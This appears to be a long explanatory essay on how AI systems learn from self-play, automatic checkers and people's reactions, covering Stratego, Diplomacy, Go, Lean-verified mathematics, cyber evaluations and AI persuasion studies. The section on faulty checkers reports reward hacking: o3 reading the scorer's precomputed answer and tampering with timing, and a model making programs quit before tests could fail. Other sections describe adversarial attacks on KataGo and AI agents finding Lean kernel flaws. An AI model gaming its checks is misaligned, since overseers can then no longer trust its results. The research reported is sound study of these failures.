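A poker player who raises only with strong cards soon stops making money from them, because the other players fold. The value of raising with a good hand therefore depends on how often the player would have raised with a bad one. A Go program can look for the move that leads to the best position, but a poker program has to work out how to play all the hands it could hold, not just the one it has.

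Poker programs managed this by tracking every hand each player might have, of which there are only 1,326 in Texas hold'em. Libratus beat top professionals at the two-player game in 2017. Pluribus, a 2019 program listed by AI Impacts (2024), beat five professionals at one table after self-play that used about $150 worth of computing.

Stratego is much harder. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board and tries to capture the other's flag, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. There are over 10^33 possible arrangements, too many to track one by one. DeepMind spent years and, by one account, millions of dollars' worth of computation on the game without surpassing the best human players.

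A program called Ataraxos did overtake them, without learning from any human games (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). One network learned to arrange the pieces and another to move them, both by self-play. To prevent circling, the researchers penalised strategies for straying too far from random play and limited the size of each change. Both the penalty and the changes started large and shrank together during training. If the penalty shrank too fast, the program improved quickly at first but then became predictable, often easy to exploit, and stopped learning.

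A third network learned from the finished program's games to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. During a match, Ataraxos uses this network to generate many possible boards that fit the play so far. It plays out each candidate move on these boards, up to 40 moves deep, and adjusts its strategy for the current turn before choosing. This takes little more than a second per move.

Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself in a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and the whole system cost a few thousand dollars to train. Against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, it won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. The margin is more impressive because Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him.

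AI has also surpassed humans at other games with hidden information. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) built the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players cannot see the whole board. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) presents the first superhuman program for Generals.io, where players raise armies, take territory and search for the enemy's base while seeing only the squares next to their own. After seven days of training on four graphics chips, the program beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

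The program's only reward was winning or losing, though its practice games averaged about 730 turns. This reward didn't help at first, because two programs moving at random almost never find each other's base. The researchers therefore started the bases only two to six squares apart and moved them further away as the program improved. Long games and hidden information are thus no longer reasons to expect self-play to fail, if there is a fast and exact simulator and there are two opposed sides. The program played only one-on-one, although the game also has team and free-for-all versions.

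### Several players and the problem of conventions

When a phone call drops, the two people can talk again if one calls back and the other waits. It does not matter who calls, but if both call they get a busy signal, and if both wait they stay disconnected. This game has two equilibria, "the original caller calls back" and "the other person calls back", and someone who has learned one will keep failing with people who follow the other.

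In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, and a strategy from one is just as safe against a strategy from another. This is not guaranteed when players can gain by coordinating. Self-play still tends to settle on a convention, but it may not be the one people use.

Researchers have studied this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers fight over a map of Europe. A player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. According to *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), the designer made sure that nobody can win without help from others. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to form alliances through their moves alone. An order to support an ally's attack works only if it matches the attack exactly.

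In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA to play Diplomacy without human data. They first tried a two-player version, France against Austria, with the same map and rules. Although a player in this version often has more than 10^20 possible sets of orders per turn, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 78% over 26 games after a correction for luck.

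In the seven-player game, by contrast, DORA scored 11.0% when it played alone against six copies of SearchBot, a strong program built on human games. An equally good player would have scored one seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot did far worse when it played alone against six copies of DORA, scoring only 1.1%.

A further test shows that DORA was not simply a weak player. The researchers trained a second DORA in the same way from a different random start. When one played against six copies of the other, it scored 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which was outnumbered. The two had apparently learned different conventions, which made them nearly useless to each other as allies.

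A variant that started from human games and then improved by self-play scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, more than twice an equal share. So human data did not hold it back against these opponents. The data taught it conventions that they shared, and self-play made it much better at using them. Against six DORAs, however, the same program scored 3.2%.

These opponents were programs that imitated people, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of how DORA would do among humans. Self-play can work with more than two players, since Pluribus won at six-player poker, although poker offers little room for alliances. It can also work in cooperative games. Ataraxos's methods also set records at Hanabi, a card game in which the whole team wins or loses together. Identical copies of a program share the conventions they learned, so the difficulty arises with partners who learned separately.

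The usual remedy is to use human data again. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that penalising a program for departing from a model of human play made it substantially stronger than a program that only imitates people, and at least as good at predicting people's moves. Meta's Cicero, which also negotiates in writing, used a similar penalty. According to AI Impacts, it finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game on a Diplomacy website. That is a very good result, but far short of AlphaZero's lead over people in chess.

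### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Even in a two-player zero-sum game, the guarantee holds only for an exact equilibrium, and real programs merely get close. Game theorists measure the shortfall as exploitability, which is how much more than the value of the game an opponent could win by playing the best reply to the program's strategy.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did and is far stronger than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program trained solely to beat KataGo. This attacker practised against a copy of KataGo that was no longer learning, and it could look up which moves KataGo's network would favour in any position. It was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo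 running at superhuman settings.

The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo does not respond to the threat until it is too late. Letting KataGo search longer helps only somewhat, as the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Human experts learned the technique and used it to beat several leading Go programs.

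The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats every human, and human amateurs beat the attacker, as in rock-paper-scissors. Self-play made KataGo excellent in the positions that strong players reach, but its practice games rarely led to these rings.

KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training, which made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence by training new attackers, which again used rings, though with different shapes inside. One won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. The developer added positions from that attack too, but another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was searching sixteen times as many positions per move.

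Trained attackers can also beat strong programs in games other than Go. Bakhtin and colleagues trained one against DORA, their two-player Diplomacy program, which top humans could not beat, and the attacker won about 90% of games. Niemeijer's three weeks with Ataraxos were a much weaker test, since no person can play millions of practice games against a fixed opponent.

"Superhuman" therefore means a program beats people who play normally, not that it is unbeatable. In a real conflict, the difference would matter most if the enemy got a copy of the system, for example by capturing a drone, and could practise against it in private. Keeping the system secret would help, but perhaps not enough, because the attack on KataGo also worked against Go programs that the attacker had never practised on.

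### Real conflicts that resemble such games

Sokota and colleagues believe their methods make practical AI achievable for many strategic problems, as long as somebody can build a fast and accurate simulator. The minimax guarantee also requires exactly two sides with directly opposed interests.

The strategic problems most like these games are small contests within a larger conflict. Two fighter pilots in a dogfight have nearly opposite goals, and engineers understand the physics of flight well enough to simulate it. The same goes for a submarine evading a hunter, or a radar operator trying to see through an enemy's jamming. In each case the main uncertainty is whether the simulator models the enemy's equipment correctly. If a simulated missile turns more slowly than the real one, an AI pilot trained against it may learn maneuvers that fail in combat.

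In computer security, an attacker who has a copy of the target's software can run it, and the copy behaves exactly as the original would under the same conditions. For widely used programs, the simulator is therefore as perfect as the one for Go. A simulator of a particular company's network is much less accurate, because an outsider can only guess at the network's layout and the company's staff.

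An election between two candidates is zero-sum, since one wins only if the other loses, but nobody can write down the rules by which voters choose. Two programs could campaign against each other in a simulator for years and learn only how to win over simulated voters.

War as a whole is even less like Go. Both sides lose lives and wealth by fighting, so both may gain from a settlement. Other countries can also join in or change sides. War games have fixed rules, but people made them up. In alliances and negotiations, a government also has to know what its actual partners will take as a promise or a threat, and DORA learned the wrong lessons about this by playing against itself.

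## Mathematics, code and hacking: learning from automatic checks

Computers can also check success in some work outside games, such as whether a proof is valid, a program passes its tests, or an intruder gets into a system. Developers can turn each of these results into a reward by writing a checker, also called a verifier. AI has already surpassed people in parts of mathematics this way, though with more human help than AlphaGo Zero needed.

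### How the checkers work

The usual checker for mathematics is Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as a programming language and proof assistant in which people write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check.

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. They start from a = 2m and b = 2n, and must find a whole number k with a + b = 2k. If they propose k = m + n, the remaining goal is 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), and a standard algebra command finishes the proof. Lean would also allow k = mn, but the remaining goal would then be 2m + 2n = 2mn, which is false for most numbers, so no valid step could finish the proof. Lean immediately rejects invalid steps, such as cancelling a number that might be zero.

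A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every finished proof, so readers don't have to trust the author, whether a person or an AI.

Tests for code are a weaker check than a proof in Lean, which covers every case. A test suite runs a program only on inputs that somebody thought of and compares the results with the expected ones. Suppose a program should identify leap years, and the tests cover 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that counts every fourth year as a leap year passes all three tests but gets 2100 wrong.

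For hacking, developers can set up a practice computer and hide a piece of text on it. An attempt succeeds if the AI returns that text. The developers can then reset the machine for another attempt, or run thousands of copies at once.

### One round of training

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) describes a common way to train a language model on such results. Each round goes as follows.

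1. The model gets a problem, such as "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5?", and writes 16 separate solutions.
2. The checker compares each final answer with the answer key, which says 47. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.
3. Each attempt gets a score called its advantage, which measures how much better it did than the group.
4. Training makes every token in the attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in the others less likely. A cap keeps any token's probability from changing too much in one round.

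The formula for the advantage is:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage rises to 3.87, so a rare success has a much larger effect than a common one. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

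The reward applies to the whole attempt, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out is reinforced as strongly as a sound one. This can't happen if the model writes its solutions in Lean, because the kernel checks the steps as well as the conclusion.

### Where the practice problems come from

Mathematics and programming have no opponent to produce new problems automatically, so researchers have tried several other ways of supplying them.

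AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's mathematics program, used problems that people had written. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, often in several versions, producing about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each one, using a search much like AlphaZero's, with proof steps in place of moves.

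Many of the translations were inaccurate, but AlphaProof could learn from them anyway. A mistranslated problem is still a precise mathematical statement, and Lean accepts only valid proofs of it.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants of each and trained on them before returning to the original. This took two to three days per problem, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

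*Absolute Zero*, by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), uses no human-written problems. One language model both sets the tasks and solves them. It has to predict the output of a short program for a given input, find an input that makes a program produce a given output, or write a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Another program can check the answers to all three kinds of task by running the code.

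The model also gets a reward for setting tasks. If it solves a task in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for setting it is 1 − s, or 0 if it never solves the task. The reward is therefore 0.875 for a task solved once in eight attempts and 0 for one solved every time, so the model learns to set tasks that it can only just solve.

Practice began from a single trivial program that returned its input. A model with 7 billion parameters gained an average of 10.2 points across standard mathematics and coding tests, slightly outperforming similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems selected by people. But the model had first learned from human text and code, and its final scores were far below those of the best models. The experiment is good evidence that a model can improve without problems supplied by people, but it does little to show that a model can pass human level that way.

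AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, uses a checker without training the language model (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores it. The model proposes changes, and the scoring program measures the results. The best programs go into a database, where the skill builds up, and the model draws its next starting points from there.

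AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record of 49 followed from a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve also attempted more than 50 open mathematical problems, matching the best known solution in about 75% of them and improving on it in about 20%. Each problem had a numerical score, such as the number of spheres touching a central one, so a slightly better attempt scored slightly higher. AlphaEvolve also improved the way Google assigns jobs to its computers, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide.

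### Mathematics in late 2026

These results now look modest beside the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI posted on October 6, 2026, all by a model it had not released. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of results, or about one for every eleven problems. Nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

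About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. But the code does not always cover a paper's main claim, and for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, it does not even state the main theorem. For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

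On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It implies that the prime numbers never stray far from their expected frequency. Few people expected the proof. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

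The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language. No human could referee that in a reasonable time, but computers confirmed it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for accepting it:

- The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.
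- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge proved with the one in Mathlib.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

One of these checkers took less than 28 minutes to check the full proof, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The proof is an extreme example of an answer that is far easier to check than to find.

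On December 2 Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a linear way. In a finite-dimensional complex space with at least two dimensions, every operator moves the points of some line through the origin only along that line. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space similarly maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the origin alone, into itself. An internal version of Claude found an operator that does not. The paper is five pages long, according to Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026). Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the Lean version from scratch and ran it through three checkers, which all accepted it. The audit also confirmed that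 the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces, which matters because mathematicians already had counterexamples in a broader class of spaces.

### What people contributed

None of these systems learned mathematics strictly without human data. They began with human writing, and people chose the problems. Their solutions also draw on earlier human work. In August 2026 a research version of Claude attempted the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie where the hypothesis predicts, up from 41.6%. Anthropic says that this result drew on decades of research by mathematicians. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how ChatGPT solved a problem with a formula that was well known in neighbouring fields but that nobody had thought to apply to this problem.

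A person also guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. According to Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and steered the search to the corresponding situation for the real problem. By the same account, Claude then made dozens of surprising contributions and "far outpaced me near the finish line".

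In some cases, people posed the question and AI found the answer. OpenAI's model worked mostly from single prompts, and Anthropic credits the invariant subspace result to its model, while researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, concludes that current AI could not have proved the Riemann Hypothesis alone. That may be true, but it would be wrong to generalise from this proof to others.

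These achievements also don't show how much of the models' skill came from practice with automatic checks and how much from training on human text. Experiments such as AlphaProof and Absolute Zero separate the two better because they measured the improvement from practice.

### Hacking

Code is valuable because banks, electricity grids and armies run on it, but hacking is the most direct way to turn a skill that can be checked automatically into power. An intruder can steal secrets or shut down equipment that an enemy needs. A program that succeeds at this can run in thousands of copies, whereas a new missile needs test flights and a factory.

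The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time in 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In April 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 73% of expert-level tasks. A year earlier, no model could complete tasks at that level.

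The institute also ran the model on a simulated company network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Such an exercise can also give a learner partial credit for each step completed, and a score from 0 to 32 could in principle carry about five bits of information.

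The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. Good performance there doesn't prove that a model could take over a well-defended network. Training only under such conditions also wouldn't reward a model for stealth. Developers could add defenders and penalties to the exercise.

AI can look for flaws in widely used software without a simulated network. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found a flaw that expert reviewers had missed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

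Lean itself has had the same trouble. Its creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities, including in Lean's kernel, where a flaw could let Lean accept a false theorem. For years people had found very few such bugs, but Breitner (2026) describes in *Riemann con leche* a sudden spike in 2026, in Lean and in other proof assistants.

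Breitner responded with a new checker, con-leche, which Claude wrote under his supervision. It comes with a proof that it will never accept a false theorem, as long as standard set theory is consistent. The software that translates con-leche into computer instructions might still have bugs, so Breitner also made a version in another programming language, where the same bug is unlikely to occur.

Defenders can also use the skills AI learns from automatic checks. An attacker needs only one flaw, but a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws. So far few programs have such proofs, and proofs can't stop employees from giving away passwords. Old systems that nobody updates are even worse off, because attackers can use newly found flaws and the owners will never install the fixes.

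### When the checker is wrong

Training strengthens whatever the checker accepts, including things its designers would have rejected. For code, the gap between what passes the tests and what people would accept can be large. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, examines this gap on SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark in which an agent fixes real problems in open-source software and a test suite judges the fixes. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into such software, to review 296 fixes by AI agents. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for maintainers sometimes rejecting good human work too.

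The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. Unlike human programmers, they also could not revise their work after a reviewer's comments. But they could not have learned from the tests how to satisfy maintainers, who also care whether code is readable, fits the rest of the project and leaves other features intact.

A learner can also earn the reward without attempting the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 model was asked to make a program run faster. The model's solution looked up the answer that the scoring system had already computed and tampered with the timing. METR found this kind of cheating in 39 of 128 attempts on one set of research engineering tasks. The rate was below 1% on a broader set, perhaps because the model could not read the scoring code for those tasks.

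Such tricks spread during training. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that a model OpenAI was training had learned to make programs quit before the tests could fail them. Developers can close each loophole they notice, but a more capable model may find one they miss. Lean has had less trouble with this, and Breitner has not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in it unless explicitly asked to.

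Errors in answer keys can cause training to reinforce mistakes. Suppose the key for the earlier problem wrongly says 53, which comes from counting the multiples of both 3 and 5 twice. Attempts that reach the correct answer, 47, earn 0. If one attempt in 16 contains the double-counting mistake, it gets an advantage of 3.87, and training makes that mistake more likely.

Several earlier studies had found that models learned surprisingly well from wrong answers. One reported that a model trained entirely on incorrect answers scored within 5% of one trained on correct answers, on a standard set of 500 problems. Zhu and Kang suspected that the data was flawed, so they inspected 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the checker sometimes failed to recognise a right answer written in a different format.

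Zhu and Kang then removed the correct answers, about 16% of the data, and trained the model again on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its accuracy on three sets of competition problems was 8.5 to 10% lower than with correct answers, and no better than that of a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Training with random numbers as answers made the model less accurate than it was before training. Five methods meant to make training more robust did not help noticeably when half of the answers were wrong. But when only a tenth were wrong, accuracy fell by just 1.5%, so an answer key doesn't have to be perfect.

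Real answer keys can be much worse than that. Zhu and Kang examined 600 examples from a widely used collection of tasks that ask a model to turn questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 (62%). Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

Lean can check a proof without an answer key, and a practice computer with a hidden text can be used to check a hack without one. This makes mathematics and hacking more robust than tasks that require people to write down the right answer. The risk in Lean is that the theorem is misstated. Xena gives the example of someone trying to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so if the author forgets to exclude it, the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.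 Lean would then accept no proof, which would alert the author. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Checking that a formal statement has its intended meaning can take a lot of human work. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of code define the terms in the theorem's statement, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully.

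### Valid proofs and theorems worth proving

Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it is important. For example, an equation giving the product of two random 50-digit numbers is very probably a theorem that nobody has stated before, and it is easy to prove. A system rewarded for new theorems could produce millions of these in a day. Absolute Zero's reward for difficulty would exclude the easiest, but hard problems can be just as unimportant.

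So far, people have solved this by choosing the problems. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that the hypothesis was worth proving because hundreds of other results depend on it. Yates does not expect the proof to produce new technology right away. Mathematicians haven't yet learned much from its 17 million lines either. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Tao argues that mathematicians should now give less credit for finding proofs and more for digesting them, which includes explaining a result and finding the right proof for it.

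Developers could try to automate the choice of problems, for example by rewarding a theorem each time a later proof uses it. But a system could then raise its score by using its own theorems in proofs that don't need them.

Someone who wants power rather than understanding could train an AI to split large numbers into their prime factors, because much of the encryption that protects internet traffic depends on this being difficult. Anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors, and can score a method by the size of the numbers it splits in an hour. Nobody knows whether a much faster method exists for ordinary computers, so the AI might practise forever without finding one.

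## Persuasion: learning from people's reactions

No program can check whether an argument will change a voter's mind, so an AI that practises persuasion has to try its arguments on people. The AI shows someone a message, its developers record the reaction, and training makes the AI more likely to produce messages that got the desired reaction. The reactions are human data, but they do not limit the AI to arguments that people have already used, as imitating human examples would.

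### Clicks, beliefs and actions

The cheapest reactions to record are often the furthest from the persuader's goal. A click arrives within seconds and costs nothing to record. A purchase is closer to what a shop wants, but much rarer. A survey can measure a change of attitude within minutes if someone pays people to answer it. Elections are harder to learn from because the secret ballot hides how each person voted, so a campaign has to rely on how people say they will vote.

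An AI can be better at changing people's attitudes without being better at getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second of two experiments, these conversations raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points, compared with conversations on a neutral topic. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05.

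Telling the models to provide information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy. One likely reason is that attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. With only fifteen combinations, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. Still, a system rewarded for survey answers might keep getting better at changing them without getting any more signatures.

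### How many people a comparison takes

People's opinions differ from one another far more than the effects of two decent messages do. To find out which message works better, researchers show each to a separate group. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

n ≈ 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's answers and δ is the difference the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

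Suppose people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25, and one of two messages moves them one point further than the other. Then n = 2 × 625 × 7.84 / 1 = 9,800 people per group, or 19,600 people. A half-point difference takes four times as many, but an eight-point difference takes only about 150 per group. It is therefore easy to show that a persuasive conversation works, but hard to tell which of two good ones is better, which is what a learner that is already good needs to know.

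Researchers can reduce the number of people needed by asking for their views before the conversation as well as after it. If the first answer predicts 80% of the variation in the second, the study needs only a fifth as many people, or 1,960 per group.

Even so, research teams run out of money quickly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paid participants about £12 an hour for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. At that rate, 19,600 conversations cost about £55,000. A platform with a billion users gets its users' reactions for free. Distinguishing a 3.3% click rate from a 3.1% one takes about 120,000 views of each advertisement, so if every user sees one advertisement a day, the platform can make about 4,000 such comparisons a day.

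A learner can also draw conclusions from many comparisons when each one is uncertain. For example, thousands of pairs of advertisements that differ in whether they open with a question can together show whether opening with a question helps.

### Meta's advertising model

Meta has used this approach on Facebook, where an AI tool suggests variations on advertisers' text. The tool's earlier models imitated advertisements that contractors or a larger language model had rewritten. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, AdLlama, which was trained on clicks.

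Many advertisers had already tested several texts with the same picture and the same audience, so any lasting difference in clicks came from the words. Meta's researchers collected about 7 million pairs of such texts, each text with at least 2,000 views. They used the pairs to train a reward model, a network that gives each text a score r, so that

P(text 1 gets the higher click rate) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

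A text that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of doing better. Reinforcement learning then trained AdLlama to write high-scoring texts, with penalties for length and for differing too much from its starting model.

The reward model was weak. It picked the better of two unseen texts 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Noise probably explains part of this. With 2,000 views and a click rate of 3%, chance typically shifts the measured rate by 0.4 percentage points, and many pairs of texts must differ by less than that.

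AdLlama improved on the imitation model anyway. For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers one of the two models, and they created about 640,000 ad variations. Advertisers with AdLlama got a 6.7% higher click rate, about 3.3% instead of 3.1%, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%. They also created 18.5% more variations, so they seem to have liked its suggestions better.

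The experiment shows that learning from reactions can beat imitation, but Meta's researchers did not compare AdLlama with expert copywriters. They also used clicks as a proxy for purchases, which were too rare to give a clear signal. AdLlama went through only one round of training, on the results of texts people had written. A system that published its own texts, saw who clicked and trained again could explore styles that no advertiser had tried.

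More rounds would need a reward model that stays accurate as AdLlama improves. When the researchers trained AdLlama for too long, its reward scores kept rising while its texts became repetitive or irrelevant, so they used a second reward model and human judges to choose an earlier version.

### Training for political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest test of AI persuasion in politics. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

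The researchers tried two ways of training for persuasion. For one, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. For the other, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and this reward model picked the one to send. The persuading model itself did not change, so the second method is a limited form of learning from results.

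| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies, open-source models | 2.32 |
| Reward model picks the replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Imitating the most persuasive conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Tailoring the conversation to the listener | 0.43 |

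For open-source models, choosing replies by their predicted effect raised persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in scale did, while copying successful conversations helped little or not at all. A persuasive conversation contains good and bad replies, and some listeners would have changed their minds anyway, so a model that copies all of it also copies much that did not help. With the reward model, a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Small groups could therefore build a strong persuader if they obtained the data.

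Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their candidate replies were so similar that the reward model had little to choose from. OpenAI's own training made a bigger difference, though outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed. Its March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, even though the two were thought to be the same size.

The more persuasive models also made more false claims. About 81% of all claims were accurate. Using the reward model on open-source models lowered their accuracy by 2.2 points, and the newer GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the older one. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer version made claims that were accurate only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions.

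The false claims seem to be a by-product, and not what persuades people. A model told to make things up made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended on the number of claims, and a model that has to produce 25 in one conversation probably runs out of good ones. The reward measured only changes of mind, so it did not discourage false claims. A developer could add a penalty for them, which would make the model less persuasive, though nobody has measured by how much.

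### AI against skilled human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) combined the existing comparisons of models and people and found no overall difference in persuasiveness. It covered only a few studies, though, and newer models have since done better against stronger opponents.

The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with four kinds of human persuader across 18,978 text conversations. The first three experiments, on British policy issues, gave these results in points on a 100-point scale.

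| Human persuaders | Their effect on attitudes | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 people from the top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed how far each of their conversations had shifted the listener and what the AI would have said instead. They improved by one point, which could be chance. Each had only about 20 earlier conversations to learn from, too few to tell which techniques added a point or two.

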